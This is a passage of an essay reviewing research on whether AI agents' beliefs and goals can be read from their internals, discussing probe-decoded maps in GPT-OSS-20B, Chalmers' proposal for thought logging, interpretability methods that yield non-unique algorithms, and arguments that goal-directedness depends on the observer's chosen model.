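The cheese channels encode one belief-like fact. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to decode an agent's whole picture of its surroundings and then judged its actions by that picture. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a text version of a grid with walls and a goal square. The model could see the entire grid and chose one step at a time.

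The researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's activations whether each cell contains the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. It labelled about 70% of cells correctly. Its maps were blurry, with walls in the wrong places, but its top prediction for the goal's position was on average less than two cells from the true position, even on the largest grids.

They then worked out the best moves on each decoded map. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, an average of 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map. The model may therefore have been pursuing the assigned goal when it made many of its mistakes, but with an inaccurate map of the grid.

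This kind of evidence was missing in the seven-cell corridor, where a step away from the coin could reflect either an unexpected desire or a false belief. A probe that showed where the agent believed the coin was could help distinguish the two.

A probe can only do this if it reads the agent's beliefs accurately, and the results leave some doubt that it does. Arghal and colleagues report that the model's moves fitted the real grid better than they fitted the decoded map. On average, 86.9% of moves were optimal on the real grid. Going by their averages, roughly 8 moves in 100 were wrong on the real grid but right on the map, and about 12 in 100 were the reverse. The map therefore explains some mistakes but makes more good moves look like mistakes.

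The researchers attribute this to reducing a blurry map to one position for the agent and one for the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions, the maps accounted for more of the moves than the real grid did. But allowing more positions makes it easier for a move to count as optimal by luck.

There is also little evidence that the model uses the map the probe decodes. The researchers replaced some of the model's activations with those from a grid in which the agent or the goal had moved. Replacing them at a single layer, at the points in the text where the researchers had decoded the map, did not change the model's choices. The choices changed only when they replaced activations in all layers at once, either where the model read the grid or just before it gave its answer. The evidence for the mouse is stronger in this respect, because editing a single activation could redirect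 it.

Some of the model's behaviour is hard to explain as a mistake about the layout. In one set of grids, the researchers added a key that opened nothing. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. They suggest the model had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games. It may have been drawn to keys for their own sake, or it may have believed it might need one. The map probe could not show which explanation was right, because it had no label for keys and was not designed to detect beliefs about what they do.

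### Logging a system's thoughts

Decoding a map is a small part of the programme that Chalmers sets out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. He aims to explain AI systems by their propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing or wanting that something is the case. A list of active concepts would not be enough, because "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether the system represents an instruction to kill humans or a prohibition on killing them. The explanation would also have to identify the system's attitude to the proposition, since expecting a war is different from wanting one.

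Chalmers's long-term aim is "thought logging", a running record of a system's most important attitudes. In his example, a chess program has the goal of winning, judges with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, adopts the goal of making that move and then makes it. A log for a CoinRun agent could distinguish "goal: touch the coin; judgement: the coin is at the end" from "goal: reach the end", although the agent would make the same moves in training either way.

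Writing such a log requires a theory of what makes an inner state represent one thing rather than another. Chalmers describes two principles that many theories share. The first, the information principle, is that a state represents what it correlates with under the relevant conditions. The second, the use principle, is that a state represents what it directs later processing and behaviour towards. The cheese channels fit both principles, since they track the cheese and editing them redirects the mouse.

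Goals are harder than beliefs to identify inside a network. Training a probe requires examples with known answers. Researchers can label examples for a belief probe in a maze because they know where the cheese is, but they have no such labels for what the agent wants. They could train a probe on agents whose goals they already knew, but they would first need another way to establish those goals. Chalmers observes that it is not obvious how to extend probing to goals, and that use-based theories often leave much indeterminate.

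*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* suggests that thought logging may face the problem of rival interpretations, which it traces to Quine and Davidson. There might be no unique sequence of attitudes to recover. If so, the log might still be useful, but its contents would depend on the interpreter's earlier choices.

The abstract describes attitudes as "radically underdetermined by the evidence", but even then a correct log could exist that nobody is able to write. Chalmers also lets the interpreter use a network's weights, activations and history, which might rule out some of the competing interpretations. If several remained, a log could record what they had in common and leave the rest open.

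Tools that resemble thought loggers now exist. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A natural language autoencoder uses one copy of a model to describe an activation in English and a second stage to turn the description back into an activation. For three Claude models, the reconstructions preserved about 60% to 80% of the original. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that this score measures how well the activations match, not whether the description is true.

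*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a test by Chalnev in which descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, although simple probes were better at classifying the same activations. A description can identify an activation without describing it accurately. Two descriptions that ascribed different goals would get the same score if they identified the same activation.

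### Several algorithms in one network

An interpreter might also hope to tell whether a network's goal is "the wall" or "the coin in levels seen so far, otherwise the wall" by finding out whether the network checks if a level is familiar. This works only if there is a fact about which steps the network takes.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether current methods identify those steps uniquely. They trained tiny networks on simple logical tasks. One was XOR, for which the correct output is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute it, for example

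$$(A \lor B) \land \lnot(A \land B) \qquad\text{or}\qquad (A \land \lnot B) \lor (\lnot A \land B).$$

The first formula checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are. The second checks, for each input, whether it is 1 while the other is 0. The two formulas always give the same output through different intermediate steps.

The researchers looked for such steps in a network with two hidden layers of three units each. They used swaps like those in the maze study, replacing part of the network's state with its state on a different input, and checked whether the output changed as a candidate algorithm predicted. They tested two algorithms. Both passed perfectly, and each passed in more than one part of the network, so by this standard there was no single answer to how the network computed XOR.

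*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under assumptions it calls reasonable, any network can be matched to any algorithm if researchers may use an arbitrarily complicated rule to translate between the network's activations and the algorithm's steps. This matters for representation because, as Geiger, Harding and Icard explain in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), what an inner state represents depends partly on its role in the algorithm that the system carries out. Rules that allow too many algorithms may therefore also allow too many claims about what the system represents.

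Looking inside the network therefore does not remove the need for something like eligibility. An interpreter free to use any translation rule could find a familiarity check in a network that just runs to the wall, much as Goodman's rules about grue fit every emerald seen so far. This worry applies less to the cheese channels because their translation rule is simple. A high value at one place in the grid stands for cheese at the same place in the maze. Anyone claiming to have found a familiarity check would need a comparably simple rule and evidence that editing the check changed where the agent went.

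Méloux and colleagues also consider requiring only that an explanation help people predict or control the network, not that it be unique. That standard would be enough for many practical purposes, but two goal ascriptions could both meet it and still differ on what the agent wants.

### In the eye of the beholder

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively from either behaviour or a network's internal states. On their view, a measurement shows how well a system fits the model that researchers chose to describe it.

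One of Rajcic and Søgaard's main arguments concerns how finely to specify a goal. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, or any piece. It might want to eat the cheese now or have it for later, or it might only want to stop being hungry. In general, suppose conditions $p_1, \dots, p_n$ describe one goal, and a second goal adds a further condition $p_{n+1}$. Rajcic and Søgaard ask how anyone could tell which of the two an agent is pursuing. However precise an ascription is, someone can always add another condition.

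They raise two further objections to looking for goals inside a network. Different systems, or different parts of the same system, can pursue the same goal by different mechanisms, so the goal may have no common internal sign. A goal may also depend partly on the environment. For example, a mouse may be searching for cheese but be aware only of searching for something yellow, so its inner states would not fully specify its goal.

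Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks. They then trained other classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. These classifiers did no better than chance, and Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals are not directly encoded in networks.

The maze results are hard to reconcile with such a general conclusion. Mini and colleagues found a representation of the mouse's target and used it to change where the mouse went. They examined the activations of one network as it ran, whereas the classifiers compared the raw weights of many networks. Two networks can compute the same thing with their hidden units in a different order, and ten units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. A method that looks for a common pattern across many networks could therefore miss something that is easy to find in each one. The networks being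 compared were also classifiers themselves, which on Butlin's account have functions but no goals.

The problem of specificity is more serious, and the edits to channel 55 do not solve it. They show that the mouse goes to a marked place, but not whether the mark means "cheese", "yellow thing" or "small object that is not a wall". To narrow this down, researchers could put a yellow gem or a grey piece of cheese in the maze, then see whether channel 55 marked it and whether the mouse went there. They could test each added condition in a similar way, by making it fail while keeping everything else the same.

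At some point, further tests will no longer distinguish between the remaining candidate goals. If nothing in the mouse's behaviour or its network depends on whether the cheese is cheddar, there is no fact about whether it wants cheddar in particular. This is harmless, like the lack of a fact about where at home the man thought he had left his keycard. "Cheese" and "cheddar" describe the same goal at different levels of detail, whereas a mouse that wants cheese and a mouse that wants to reach the corner would take different corridors.

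The dependence of content on the environment causes less trouble for prediction than it may seem to. Chalmers distinguishes content that depends on a system's surroundings from "narrow" content, which depends only on the system's internal states. An interpreter could predict where the mouse will go from the claim that it is looking for the yellow thing in the maze, without deciding whether it is looking for cheese as such.

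Rajcic and Søgaard are right that every measurement depends on a choice of candidate goals. The mice that relied on one colour channel showed that a short list of candidates can mislead. But once researchers have fixed the candidates and the test, they can't choose the result. Anyone who repeats the swaps at the fork should find that moving the cheese matters more than changing the rest of the maze. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using such measures as practical tools, if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures only in suitable settings.

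Their scepticism is more persuasive about how many goals the mouse has. Subtracting the cheese vector while adding the top-right vector produced both effects, which suggests that the attractions to the cheese and to the corner are at least partly separate. But they could be two goals or two considerations within one goal. A switch would be easier to recognize if editing some part of the network abruptly stopped the mouse from pursuing the cheese while channel 55 still marked the cheese. If edits only ever weakened the pursuit gradually, there would be less reason to count two goals instead of one.
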